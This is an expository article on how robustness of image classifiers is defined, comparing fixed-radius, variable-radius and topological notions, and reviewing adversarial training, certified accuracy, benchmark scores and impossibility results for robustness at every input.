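# Defining the robustness of a classifier: fixed radii, variable radii and other notions of nearness

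## Radii, neighbourhoods and what it means for a label to be stable

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that gives every input exactly one label from a finite list. It might label photographs with the names of road signs, or scanned characters with the ten digits. A classifier is robust at an input if small changes to the input do not change its label. Many accurate classifiers are not robust. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023), an Oxford thesis in learning theory, reproduces a well-known example from Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in which a neural network labels a picture of a school bus as an ostrich after a slight change to the pixels. Changing the physical object can also change the label. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026), a paper that applies tools from the theory of knowledge to the subject, starts with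 a stop sign that a model classifies as a speed limit sign once someone has put a small sticker on it.

The definition so far doesn't specify how small a "small change" is, or whether every input has to pass or only some of them.

### Classifiers, distances and balls

A classifier is a map $f: X \to C$, where $X$ is the set of possible inputs and $C$ is the finite set of labels. A greyscale image with $n$ pixels is a list of $n$ numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, each between 0 for black and 1 for white, so $X$ lies in $n$-dimensional space. Hornischer restricts $X$ further to lists that represent realistic images, because most lists of pixel values look like static and don't need stable labels.

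Two distances between images do most of the work in this field. One is the largest change to any single pixel, the other is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change:

$$d_\infty(x, x') = \max_i |x_i - x'_i|, \qquad d_2(x, x') = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

Largest pixel change and Euclidean length can disagree about which of two alterations to an image is bigger. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all), brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a largest pixel change of 0.1 and a Euclidean length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. Switching one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both measures. The single flipped pixel is therefore ten times the bigger alteration by largest pixel change, but nearly three times the smaller by Euclidean length. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the distance and the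 radius as modelling assumptions that specify what an attacker may do, not as a full theory of which images look alike.

Given a distance $d$ and a radius $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the ball around $x$ is the set of inputs no further away than $\varepsilon$:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' \in X : d(x, x') \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Some authors, including Hornischer, write $<$ instead of $\le$, which matters only for inputs exactly $\varepsilon$ away. If $x$ has the true label $y$, an adversarial example for $x$ is a point $x'$ in the ball with $f(x') \neq y$. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that have no adversarial example, meaning that $f(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in $B_\varepsilon(x)$. Since $x$ lies in its own ball, robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. It also cannot rise as $\varepsilon$ grows.

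### One radius for all, or one for each

Robust accuracy is a score, but a definition of "robust classifier" needs a yes-or-no condition. There are at least three ways to define one using the ball. Let $T$ be the set of test inputs.

- **Fixed radius at every input.** There is an $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, for every $x$ in $X$, the label is constant on $B_\varepsilon(x)$.
- **Fixed radius at the test inputs.** There is an $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, for every $x$ in $T$, the label is constant on $B_\varepsilon(x)$.
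- **Variable radius.** For every $x$ in $X$ there is an $\varepsilon > 0$ such that the label is constant on $B_\varepsilon(x)$.

Both fixed-radius conditions put "there is" before "for every", so a single radius must work for all the inputs in question. In practice, an engineer chooses the radius in advance, say 0.1, and checks whether it works. The variable-radius condition swaps the two phrases, so the radius may depend on the input. Hornischer calls fixed-radius robustness uniform and variable-radius robustness non-uniform.

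A toy case shows how much the swap matters. The inputs are single-pixel images, so $X$ is the interval $[0,1]$ and both distances reduce to $|x - x'|$. The classifier labels an image "dark" if its brightness is below 0.5 and "light" otherwise.

| Brightness | Label | Constant within 0.1? | Constant within 0.01? | Constant within some radius of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | dark | yes | yes | yes, any radius below 0.3 |
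| 0.45 | dark | no | yes | yes, any radius below 0.05 |
| 0.499 | dark | no | no | yes, any radius below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | light | no | no | no |
| 0.7 | light | yes | yes | yes, any radius up to 0.2 |

With a radius of 0.1, the inputs that fail are exactly those from 0.4 up to, but not including, 0.6. If all brightnesses are equally likely, that is a fifth of inputs. With a radius of 0.01, the failing band runs from 0.49 to 0.51 and contains a fiftieth of inputs. The band shrinks with the radius but always contains 0.5, so no choice of $\varepsilon$ makes the classifier satisfy the fixed-radius condition at every input.

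Restricting the condition to test inputs changes the verdict. Suppose the test set is 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.95, and the classifier labels all five correctly. At radius 0.1 only 0.45 fails, so robust accuracy is 80 per cent. At radius 0.04 all five pass. If each input in a finite test set has a positive radius of its own, the smallest of these is also positive and works for them all, so the order of the two phrases makes no difference. The strength of the condition then depends only on how large a radius one requires. Robustness at the test inputs also doesn't guarantee robustness at new ones. An image with brightness 0.48 fails at radius 0.04, even though all five test inputs pass. Hornischer gives a similar reason for wanting more than "local" robustness, meaning robustness at a given input, which is that whoever deploys a model needs the property to hold at inputs the model did not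 see in training.

Under the variable-radius condition, every brightness passes except 0.5. An input just below the threshold gets a very small radius. At 0.5 the label is "light", but every positive radius includes dark images, so no radius works. Labelling 0.5 "dark" instead does not remove the failure, because every positive radius then includes light images.

### Open sets, boundaries and connected spaces

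The variable-radius condition depends very little on distance, since any positive radius is enough. Topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness without measuring it, provides terms for describing such a condition.

A set $U$ of inputs is open if every member of $U$ has some ball around it that lies inside $U$. The dark images form an open set, because a small enough ball around 0.499 stays below 0.5, and 0 has no neighbours below it. The light images do not, because every ball around 0.5 contains dark images. The light images other than 0.5 form an open set. More generally, a topology on $X$ is any collection of subsets of $X$, called open, that contains the empty set, $X$, every union of its members, and every intersection of finitely many of them.

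Open sets let us state the variable-radius condition without a radius. A label is robust at $x$ if it is constant on some open set containing $x$. This is open-neighbourhood robustness. *Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026) builds a formal logic on this definition and expresses it using the interior of a set, which is the largest open set inside it. In the toy case, the light images are those in $[0.5, 1]$. The interior of this set is $(0.5, 1]$, which contains exactly the images that are robustly light.

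The restatement has two consequences that will matter. The first concerns the quarrel between distances. For images with $n$ pixels,

$$d_\infty(x,x') \le d_2(x,x') \le \sqrt{n}\; d_\infty(x,x'),$$

so every Euclidean ball contains a smaller largest-pixel-change ball with the same centre, and the other way round. For 784 pixels the radius has to shrink by a factor of 28 at worst. An input that has a positive radius under one distance therefore has one under the other, and the two distances yield the same open sets. Hornischer counts this as a real advantage of the variable-radius definition, because nobody has settled which distance is the right one; the same holds for every distance that comes from a norm, the general notion of length for vectors. Fixed-radius robustness has no such protection. Change the distance while keeping $\varepsilon$, and different inputs pass.

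The other consequence is that the open sets need not come from a distance, so robustness depends on which topology is chosen. A useful definition needs a topology between two extremes. If only the empty set and $X$ are open, the only neighbourhood of any input is the whole space, and a classifier with more than one label is robust nowhere. If every subset is open, the set containing only a given input is a neighbourhood of that input, and every classifier is robust everywhere. Pichler and Tagliaferri point out this second problem in their own framework.

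The decision boundary consists of the inputs that have differently labelled inputs arbitrarily near them. In the toy case it is the single point 0.5. An input lies on the boundary exactly when it has no open neighbourhood with a constant label, so the boundary is the set of inputs where open-neighbourhood robustness fails. A space is connected if it cannot be split into two disjoint non-empty open sets. The interval $[0,1]$ is connected, and dividing it into dark and light does not count as such a split because the light part is not open.

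On a connected input space, a classifier whose label is constant on an open neighbourhood of each input can use only one label, as both *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) and *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023) observe. In the toy case, removing the single brightness 0.5 disconnects the input space. Each remaining input then has its own radius within which the label is constant, so the variable-radius condition holds. The fixed-radius condition still fails, because there are dark and light images arbitrarily close together on either side of the hole. Satisfying it requires removing an interval of positive width. If no image has a brightness strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, the nearest dark and light images are 0.2 apart, and a radius of 0.1 works everywhere.

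### Constant labels and correct labels

All three conditions above compare the classifier only with itself, so they can hold for a classifier that is wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every input the same label. No perturbation can change its output, so it is perfectly robust at any radius, but it is useless. Its fault is the opposite of the one in the school bus example, because its label stays the same even when the input is changed enough to alter its true class.

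The obvious fix is to require that the label be correct throughout the ball. Write $t(x)$ for the true label of $x$. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that the literature was using three tests for whether a nearby input $x'$ counts as a successful attack. The attack succeeds under the first test if $f(x') \neq f(x)$, meaning that the classifier's label changes, under the second if $f(x') \neq t(x)$, and under the third if $f(x') \neq t(x')$. Only the third guarantees that the classifier is wrong about $x'$. The three tests agree if the classifier is right about the original inputs and the true label never changes inside a ball, but they can disagree otherwise.

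The two notions give different results in the toy case. Suppose that dark images end and light ones begin at 0.5. The classifier's label is then correct throughout every ball of any radius, but for a fifth of the inputs it is not constant within 0.1. Gourdeau gives a starker example, in which the inputs are strings of bits and the permitted change is flipping one bit. The true label is 1 when three particular bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise, and all strings are equally likely. By her formula, the true rule fails on half of the strings, those where the three bits are all 1 or exactly one of them is 0. A classifier that always answers 0 fails on only an eighth. Minimising robust error in this sense therefore favours the constant classifier over the true rule.

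Gourdeau uses the terms "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball", which also appear in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019). Her "constant" version requires the label to be right at the centre, which makes it the complement of robust accuracy as defined above. From here on, "robust" means only that the label stays constant in the neighbourhood, unless the word "correct" appears. Robust accuracy also requires the label to be correct at the centre.

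Most work uses constancy for a practical reason. Checking it requires only the classifier and, for robust accuracy, the true label of the test input. To check correctness throughout a ball, one would need the true label of every point in it, and no one has a formula for that with photographs. How well constancy substitutes for correctness depends on the data. Gourdeau contrasts two standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, classes such as boats and dogs lie far apart, so a small ball is unlikely to contain both. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8, and some images could pass for either a 1 or a 7. It is not obvious that the label should stay constant around such images.

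Hornischer describes a problem with choosing the radius that remains even when correctness is set aside. A single radius for every input is too strict, because inputs close enough to the decision boundary cannot meet it. If the radius can instead vary by input and shrink without limit, almost any classifier can pass, sometimes with radii too small for a computer to represent, so the requirement is too lenient. Setting a minimum radius prevents this, but the minimum is itself a fixed radius, so inputs near the boundary fail again.

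## The case for one fixed radius

People who use a fixed radius answer Hornischer's complaint by pointing out that they require a constant label only around test inputs, which are images that somebody photographed or scanned. A classifier with two labels must have a boundary somewhere, but the boundary does not reduce robust accuracy if it stays more than $\varepsilon$ away from all such images. Their other arguments concern the benefits of agreeing on a single radius before the work starts.

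### A budget set in advance

Computer security starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. In the usual threat model for image classifiers, the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, call this number the adversarial budget. Many comparisons use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel colour images, and a budget of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight steps.

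Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the defender's task as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, $L$ is a penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled images. The attacker picks the change $\delta$ that makes the penalty largest, and the defender picks the parameters that keep this worst case small. Neither $x$ nor $\theta$ appears in the bound on $\delta$, so the defender can set the bound before seeing an image or a trained network. This is convenient, and it also prevents the defender from choosing each image's radius after training and reporting whatever radius the network happened to withstand.

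The bound also gives attackers a definite region to search. In projected gradient descent, the standard method, the attacker starts from a random point in the ball, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the penalty, pulls any pixel that has moved by more than 8/255 back to that limit, and repeats. Adversarial training runs the same search during training and teaches the network the right label for the images it finds. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 each.

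Proofs of robustness use the same ball as attacks, but give a lower bound on robust accuracy instead of an upper one. Computing a network's robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases, so *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) restricts attention to 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output scores never change by more than the input moves. Within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an image, no score can change by more than $\varepsilon$, so if the image's top score leads the runner-up by more than $2\varepsilon$, every point in the ball gets the same label. Certified accuracy is the share of images that have such a proof and a correct label. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, accuracy under attack can never fall below it. Robust accuracy lies between the two figures. For one 2020 model,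 RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists 32.24 per cent proven and 32.64 per cent under attack, so its robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. The two figures bound the same quantity only because the proof and the attack use the same radius.

A shared radius lets people compare models they have not run themselves. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) follows an existing benchmark's protocol at 8/255 and reruns none of the earlier methods. It claims 50.45 per cent accuracy under attack for a low-compute form of adversarial training, 0.46 percentage points above the best published rival. A gap that small would mean nothing if the two methods had been tested at different radii. RobustBench even flags models whose authors used 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

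### How far apart the classes lie

Checking a fixed radius around each test input also supports a modest claim about new inputs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) use "astuteness" in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* to mean robust accuracy over the whole population, which is the probability that a newly drawn image passes. If 10,000 test images are a random draw, the share that pass estimates this probability with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. This partly answers Hornischer's worry about unseen inputs. The estimate doesn't guarantee that any particular new image will pass, and it no longer applies if new images come from a different source.

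Whether a given radius is too large depends on how close images of different classes are to one another. Yang and colleagues measured this for four image collections, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel. They compared each training and test image with the nearest training image of another class. The last column below is half the smallest distance found, which is the largest radius at which balls around differently labelled images cannot overlap, except perhaps at their edges.

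| Collection | Usual radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest radius with room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

All four datasets leave room for a fixed radius, though SVHN leaves the least. The SVHN figure depends on leaving out three of 73,257 training images: two copies of the same picture with different labels, and one image that was mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

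From the separation, Yang and colleagues proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose images of different classes always lie at least $2r$ apart, and label every conceivable input with the class of the nearest image. Take an input $x'$ closer than $r$ to an image $x$ of class $y$. For any image $z$ of another class, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x', z) \;\ge\; d(x, z) - d(x, x') \;>\; 2r - r \;=\; r \;>\; d(x', x),$$

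so the nearest image to $x'$ belongs to class $y$, and $x'$ gets the right label. For CIFAR-10 this works at any radius below 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

The theorem assumes that we know every image each class can contain. If we have only a finite collection, the nearest-image rule is guaranteed to be right only near the images in that collection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that if close pairs of images from different classes exist in the wider population, they are rare enough not to turn up in test sets. Their 2020 result answered a claim current at the time, that robustness and accuracy must conflict because the classes are too close together. Yang and colleagues blamed training instead, because the most robust methods they tried did much better on training images than on test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* later reached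 a similar view, that robust classifiers which generalise are hard to learn and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

### Scores at 8/255

The leaderboard figures fit that diagnosis. In April 2026, RobustBench listed an ordinarily trained network with 94.78 per cent accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0.0 per cent under attack at 8/255. The 2018 model that established adversarial training scored 44.04 per cent under attack. The best model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, reached 73.71 per cent under attack and 93.68 per cent on unaltered images, after training on an additional 300 million synthetic images. The top of the table has not changed for a while. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, took 98 robust models from this part of the leaderboard, the newest from 2024.

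The 73.71 per cent is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it counts images on which AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, failed, and a better attack could succeed on some of them. This happened with MeanSparse, an add-on to the same network. MeanSparse scored 75.28 per cent against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack within the same ball cut that to 73.10. The correction was easy to make because the radius was already fixed.

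*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a higher figure, 76.4 per cent, after replacing the last stage of the leading network. Wang uses his own attack protocol, under which the original network scores 74.1 per cent, so his figures are not quite comparable with the leaderboard's. He says the new stage obstructs the usual gradient-based attacks, and he attacks substitute models to get round this. The new stage also compares each image with class averages computed partly from the other images processed alongside it, so an image's label can depend on those other images, and the network is then not strictly a classifier. Until others have attacked the new network, 73.71 per cent is the safer figure.

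### What a small radius costs

The separation argument fails if classes overlap, as they do when the same picture could show either of two things. Defenders have a different argument for that case. The share of images that fail a robustness test splits into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{ordinary error} + \Pr\big(\text{right label, but another label within } \varepsilon\big).$$

The second part shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does, so when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the classifier with the lowest robust error should resemble the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest ordinary error.

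A one-pixel example shows the size of the effect. Suppose night photographs are twice as common as day photographs, and that brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $\tfrac{4}{3}(1-x)$ for night pictures and $\tfrac{2}{3}x$ for day pictures (each density includes how common its class is). The Bayes classifier answers "night" below the point where the densities cross, $x = 2/3$, and is wrong 22.2 per cent of the time. Now let an attacker shift the brightness by $\varepsilon$. With a threshold at $t$, the attacker succeeds on night pictures brighter than $t - \varepsilon$ and day pictures darker than $t + \varepsilon$, so the robust error is

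$$R(t) = \int_{t-\varepsilon}^{1} \tfrac{4}{3}(1-x)\,dx + \int_{0}^{t+\varepsilon} \tfrac{2}{3}x\,dx.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $t = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{3}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the best threshold moves from 0.667 to 0.7, and ordinary error rises only to 22.3 per cent. The robust error at that threshold is 32 per cent, most of which is unavoidable because the classes overlap so much. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.112, answering "night" to every picture has less robust error than any threshold, even though it is wrong for a third of them.

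Morris and Murray proved a general version of the small-radius claim. They consider two classes in $d$-dimensional space with a known distribution, count each error as 1, and let a classifier assign the first label to any measurable set of inputs. The Bayes classifier must be unique, which holds if the difference between the two class densities varies smoothly and has a slope bounded away from zero wherever the densities are equal. Under these and some further regularity conditions, the classifiers that minimize robust error converge to the Bayes classifier in Hausdorff distance on every bounded region as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0.

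Convergence in Hausdorff distance rules out errors that earlier results allowed. Those results measured the total volume on which two classifiers disagree, which can be tiny even if one of them has a thin spike or a stray island of the wrong label far from the true boundary. Hausdorff distance is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other region, so a stray island keeps it large however small the island is.

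Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a bound on the distance between the two classifiers that shrinks faster as $\varepsilon$ does. The 2024 bound was a multiple of $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data, and is almost useless for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ this factor is $(8/255)^{1/3074}$, or about 0.999. In any dimension, the new bound is a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if the Bayes classifier's boundary may have corners, and a multiple of $\varepsilon$ if it is smooth. The one-pixel threshold moves by $\varepsilon/3$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$, as in the smooth case. The result holds for distances from any norm, with smoothness suitably defined for each, and examples in the paper indicate that neither exponent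 can be improved.

This result still describes only how the penalty scales, and it gives no usable figure for photographs at 8/255. In the smooth case, the factor multiplying $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the dimension. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, but it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ samples, with $C$ between 3/2 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits.

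Robustness and accuracy do conflict in some well-known examples. Morris and colleagues explain that these don't contradict their theorem because the proofs of conflict cover only linear classifiers, which separate classes with a flat surface. A classifier free to take any shape can become robust with less loss of accuracy. The theorem also assumes that images are possible everywhere, with no empty gap between the classes, while Yang and colleagues require such a gap. No single dataset can satisfy both sets of assumptions, so a defender of a fixed radius has to use the two arguments for different cases. Robustness within a radius below half the gap's width requires no loss of accuracy, and if the classes instead meet in the regular way the theorem requires, robustness within a small radius requires little.

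### When the true class changes inside the ball

In the one-pixel example, a large budget made a constant answer the best one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, by Jacobsen and colleagues, examines a less extreme version of the same fault. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, and each lies on one of two spheres with a common centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. An ideal classifier would measure a point's distance from the centre and compare it with 1.15. The paper's classifier computes the distance from only the first 490 coordinates and ignores the other ten. It is still right nearly every time on randomly drawn test points, because ten coordinates out of 500 usually contribute very little to the distance.

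An attacker can exploit the hidden coordinates in two ways. The first is to start from a point on the outer sphere, shrink its 490 visible coordinates and enlarge its ten hidden ones to compensate. The point stays on the outer sphere but the classifier now places it on the inner one, which makes it an ordinary adversarial example. The second is to start from a point on the inner sphere and enlarge only the hidden coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The true class changes but the classifier's label doesn't, so a test for constant labels would count this as a success for the classifier.

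Jacobsen and colleagues then tried this on MNIST with people as judges. They altered test digits to look more like digits of another class, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. By plurality vote, the altered image had become a different digit in 21 per cent of cases. When 70 per cent of the judges had to agree, the count was 14 out of 100. This can happen even though the measurements above put MNIST images of different classes at least 0.737 apart, more than twice the radius of 0.3, because those measurements cover only images in the dataset, and a ball around one of them also contains images that are not in it.

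Every network trained to resist changes of this kind still classified the images that had changed class as the old digit. An undefended network did too, so this part of the study doesn't show that robust training makes the fault worse. The results for an attack that limits how many pixels change are better evidence that it does. A network defended against that attack agreed with the judges on 38 per cent of the changed digits, compared with 54 per cent for the undefended network. Another robust model, however, agreed with them on 58 per cent.

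Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem at the standard CIFAR-10 setting. Their network failed on 2,629 attacked test images. Three people and GPT-4 classified those images, and the researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 were invalid. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had in effect changed the picture into one of a different animal or vehicle. Assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly, the researchers estimated average human accuracy on the attacked test set at 90.46 per cent. Their projections for ever larger networks and datasets also level off near 90 per cent. The three people all belonged to the research team, so the match is suggestive at best. If their judgements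 are roughly right, though, a classifier with perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 would have to give some images their original label even though people no longer see that class in them.

Wang traces a similar tension to the last stage of a network. Scoring classes by distance to a class centre, instead of by the usual weighted sums, makes that stage less sensitive to changes in its input. This helps it resist an attacker's changes, but it also misses some of the differences between classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the switch raised one model's accuracy under one attack by 4.6 points. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, it lowered another model's accuracy under attack from 58.3 to 55.1 per cent and its ordinary accuracy by two points.

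Defenders of a fixed radius can accept all of this and choose a smaller one. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, so a ball of smaller radius around a point on one sphere can't reach the other. A typical inner point has to move about 0.7 before the attack through the hidden coordinates succeeds. The MNIST study used a radius three times the one in Yang and colleagues' table. For CIFAR-10, researchers also certify networks at 2/255. Bartoldson and colleagues prefer to keep 8/255 and discard the invalid images, which raises their network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

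One of Jacobsen and colleagues' examples is harder to fix in this way. They altered a photograph of a tennis ball twice, once by adding noise that is nearly impossible to see and once by turning the ball into a strawberry. The noise moved the image a Euclidean distance of 24.3 and the strawberry only 23.2, so any radius large enough to include the harmless change also includes the one that alters the subject. The problem here is the distance measure as well as the radius, but the definition leaves the choice of both open. A radius fixed in advance could therefore still be the right kind of requirement, even if 0.3 is too large for MNIST and Euclidean distance is a poor guide to photographs. The finding that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others comes closer to an objection to fixed radii, because a single radius has to be small enough for the closest pair even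 if the other pairs would allow a larger one.

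## Why no classifier can be robust at every input

Defenders of a fixed radius apply it only around test images. If the label has to stay constant around every possible input, no classifier that uses two labels can be robust, however small the radius. Giving each input its own radius doesn't change this.

### Thirty-two steps between any two images

Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and suppose a classifier's label never changes as long as no pixel moves by more than 8/255. Take any two images $x$ and $y$ of the same size and fade one into the other in 32 equal steps:

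$$x_k = x + \tfrac{k}{32}(y - x), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 32.$$

Every $x_k$ is a possible image, because each of its pixels lies between the corresponding pixels of $x$ and $y$. In one step no pixel moves by more than 1/32, which is 0.03125, and 8/255 is about 0.03137. So each image lies in the ball around the one before it and must share its label:

$$f(x) = f(x_1) = \dots = f(x_{31}) = f(y).$$

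Since $x$ and $y$ could be any two images, the classifier gives every image the same label.

A sequence like this, in which each input counts as near the next, is called a chain. A smaller radius only makes the chain longer: at 2/255 it takes 128 steps. Chains also exist under Euclidean distance. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, certify digit classifiers at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Two images of 784 pixels are never more than 28 apart, so 18 steps are enough to link any two. Chains also link stored images, whose pixels take only 256 values.

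The argument also shows where to look for failures. If the classifier labels $x$ "cat" and $y$ "dog", the label changes at some step between them, and the classifier is not robust at the images on either side of that step. These images may well be half-faded mixtures of a cat and a dog that no camera would produce, so a defender who tests only photographs can disregard the proof.

### Why separate radii do not help

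The chain proof needs one radius that works at every input. If the radius can shrink from one input to the next, the steps can get shorter and shorter and never reach $y$.

If a classifier labels $x$ "cat" and $y$ "dog", then the straight line from $x$ to $y$ contains a point $z$ where the initial unbroken run of "cat" ends. If $z$ is labelled "cat", there are inputs with other labels arbitrarily close beyond it. If $z$ has another label, there are inputs labelled "cat" arbitrarily close before it. In both cases, every ball around $z$ contains inputs with different labels, so the classifier is not robust at $z$ for any positive radius.

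The topological version of the argument does not require straight lines or distances. Let $U_c$ be the set of inputs with label $c$, and suppose every input has an open neighbourhood on which the label is constant. Then $U_c$ is a union of such neighbourhoods, so it is open. The sets for different labels are disjoint and cover the space. If the classifier used two or more labels, one of these sets and the union of the others would split the space into two disjoint non-empty open sets, which is impossible if the space is connected.

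*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* states the result in terms of continuity, and concludes that a non-constant classifier on a connected cube is not computable in a standard theory of computing with real numbers. In that theory, a program reads its input as a series of ever finer approximations. It has to answer after finitely many of them, so every input that fits those approximations gets the same answer.

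In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) use the line between two differently labelled inputs to argue for the much stronger conclusion that nobody can certify robustness, and that competition results declaring networks robust are "necessarily incorrect". Their example is a classifier trained on five numbers, 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, whose label changes at about 0.6946. The classifier is robust at all five training points for any radius below 0.0054, but it is not robust for any radius at the point where the label changes.

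That goes too far, because a proof that the label is constant within 0.005 of 0.7 is correct, and the failure at 0.6946 doesn't contradict it. Their criticism does apply to anyone who uses such proofs to support a claim about all inputs, and the definition of certified robustness they quote from the literature requires a guarantee at "any input".

### Ways of escape

The impossibility depends on what the definition demands, so researchers have changed the demand in several ways.

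One response is to exempt inputs near the decision boundary. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) do this in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* by using confidence, the probability a network assigns to its chosen label. They compare two conditions, each with a confidence threshold $\tau$. The asymmetric condition requires that if the confidence at $x$ exceeds $\tau$, every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ has the same label as $x$. The symmetric condition requires this only of inputs whose own confidence also exceeds $\tau$, so it allows the label to change to one assigned with lower confidence.

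Their example has a single number $x$ as input, and the classifier answers A if $x \ge 0$ and B otherwise, with confidence

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|x|}}.$$

This exceeds 0.75 when $|x|$ is greater than $\ln 3$, about 1.10. Confident inputs with different labels are therefore more than about 2.20 apart, so the classifier meets the symmetric condition at radius 1.5. It fails the asymmetric condition at that radius because 1.1 is a confident A, while −0.4, at a distance of 1.5, is a B with 60 per cent confidence. The largest radius the classifier can satisfy is about 1.10 under the asymmetric condition and 2.20 under the symmetric one.

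Someone still has to choose the confidence threshold. For a given class and kind of perturbation, *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) searches for the smallest confidence above which the classifier is robust at every input. If that confidence is very high, few useful inputs may reach it.

A closely related approach is to change the classifier's outputs. Leino and colleagues add a label that means "no answer" and let it agree with every other label. This breaks the chain, because agreement is no longer transitive: "cat" agrees with "no answer" and "no answer" agrees with "dog", but "cat" doesn't agree with "dog". Low confidence plays the same role in the symmetric condition. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) uses ties to get the same effect. In a strip between two classes, their scores are equal and either label is acceptable. A classifier could also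 return a set of labels. All of these approaches need a separate check that the classifier is useful, since one that never answers passes at any radius. As such a check, Leino and colleagues report that at radius 1.58 their network gives a correct and certified answer on 63 per cent of test digits.

One can also change which inputs count as near. The chain proof works for any symmetric relation of nearness, and it shows that a robust classifier must give the same label to all inputs linked by chains. Such a classifier can have as many labels as there are separate groups of linked inputs, but it is difficult to find a relation under which no chain runs from cats to dogs. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) divides a classifier into a feature extractor and a simple decision based on the features, and considers distances between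 features. But if the features vary continuously with the pixels, small enough steps in pixels are also small steps in features, and a finite chain still joins any two images, so a new distance is not enough by itself. A similar problem arises in human perception, with chains of stimuli in which nobody can tell neighbours apart.

### Asking only around the data

The remaining escape is the one that defenders of a fixed radius already use, which is to require a constant label only around the data. This works if there are gaps between the classes, and the proof of the following lemma from Leino and colleagues shows how wide they must be. Suppose a classifier is robust at radius $r$ around two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and gives them different labels. If they were at most $2r$ apart, their midpoint would lie in both closed balls and would need both labels. So

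$$f(x_1) \ne f(x_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; d(x_1, x_2) > 2r.$$

At a radius of 8/255, the classes must be more than 0.063 apart, measured by the largest change in any pixel. The CIFAR-10 images that Yang and colleagues measured easily meet this requirement. It is harder to say whether the wider population of images does, because new images can fall in the gaps between classes.

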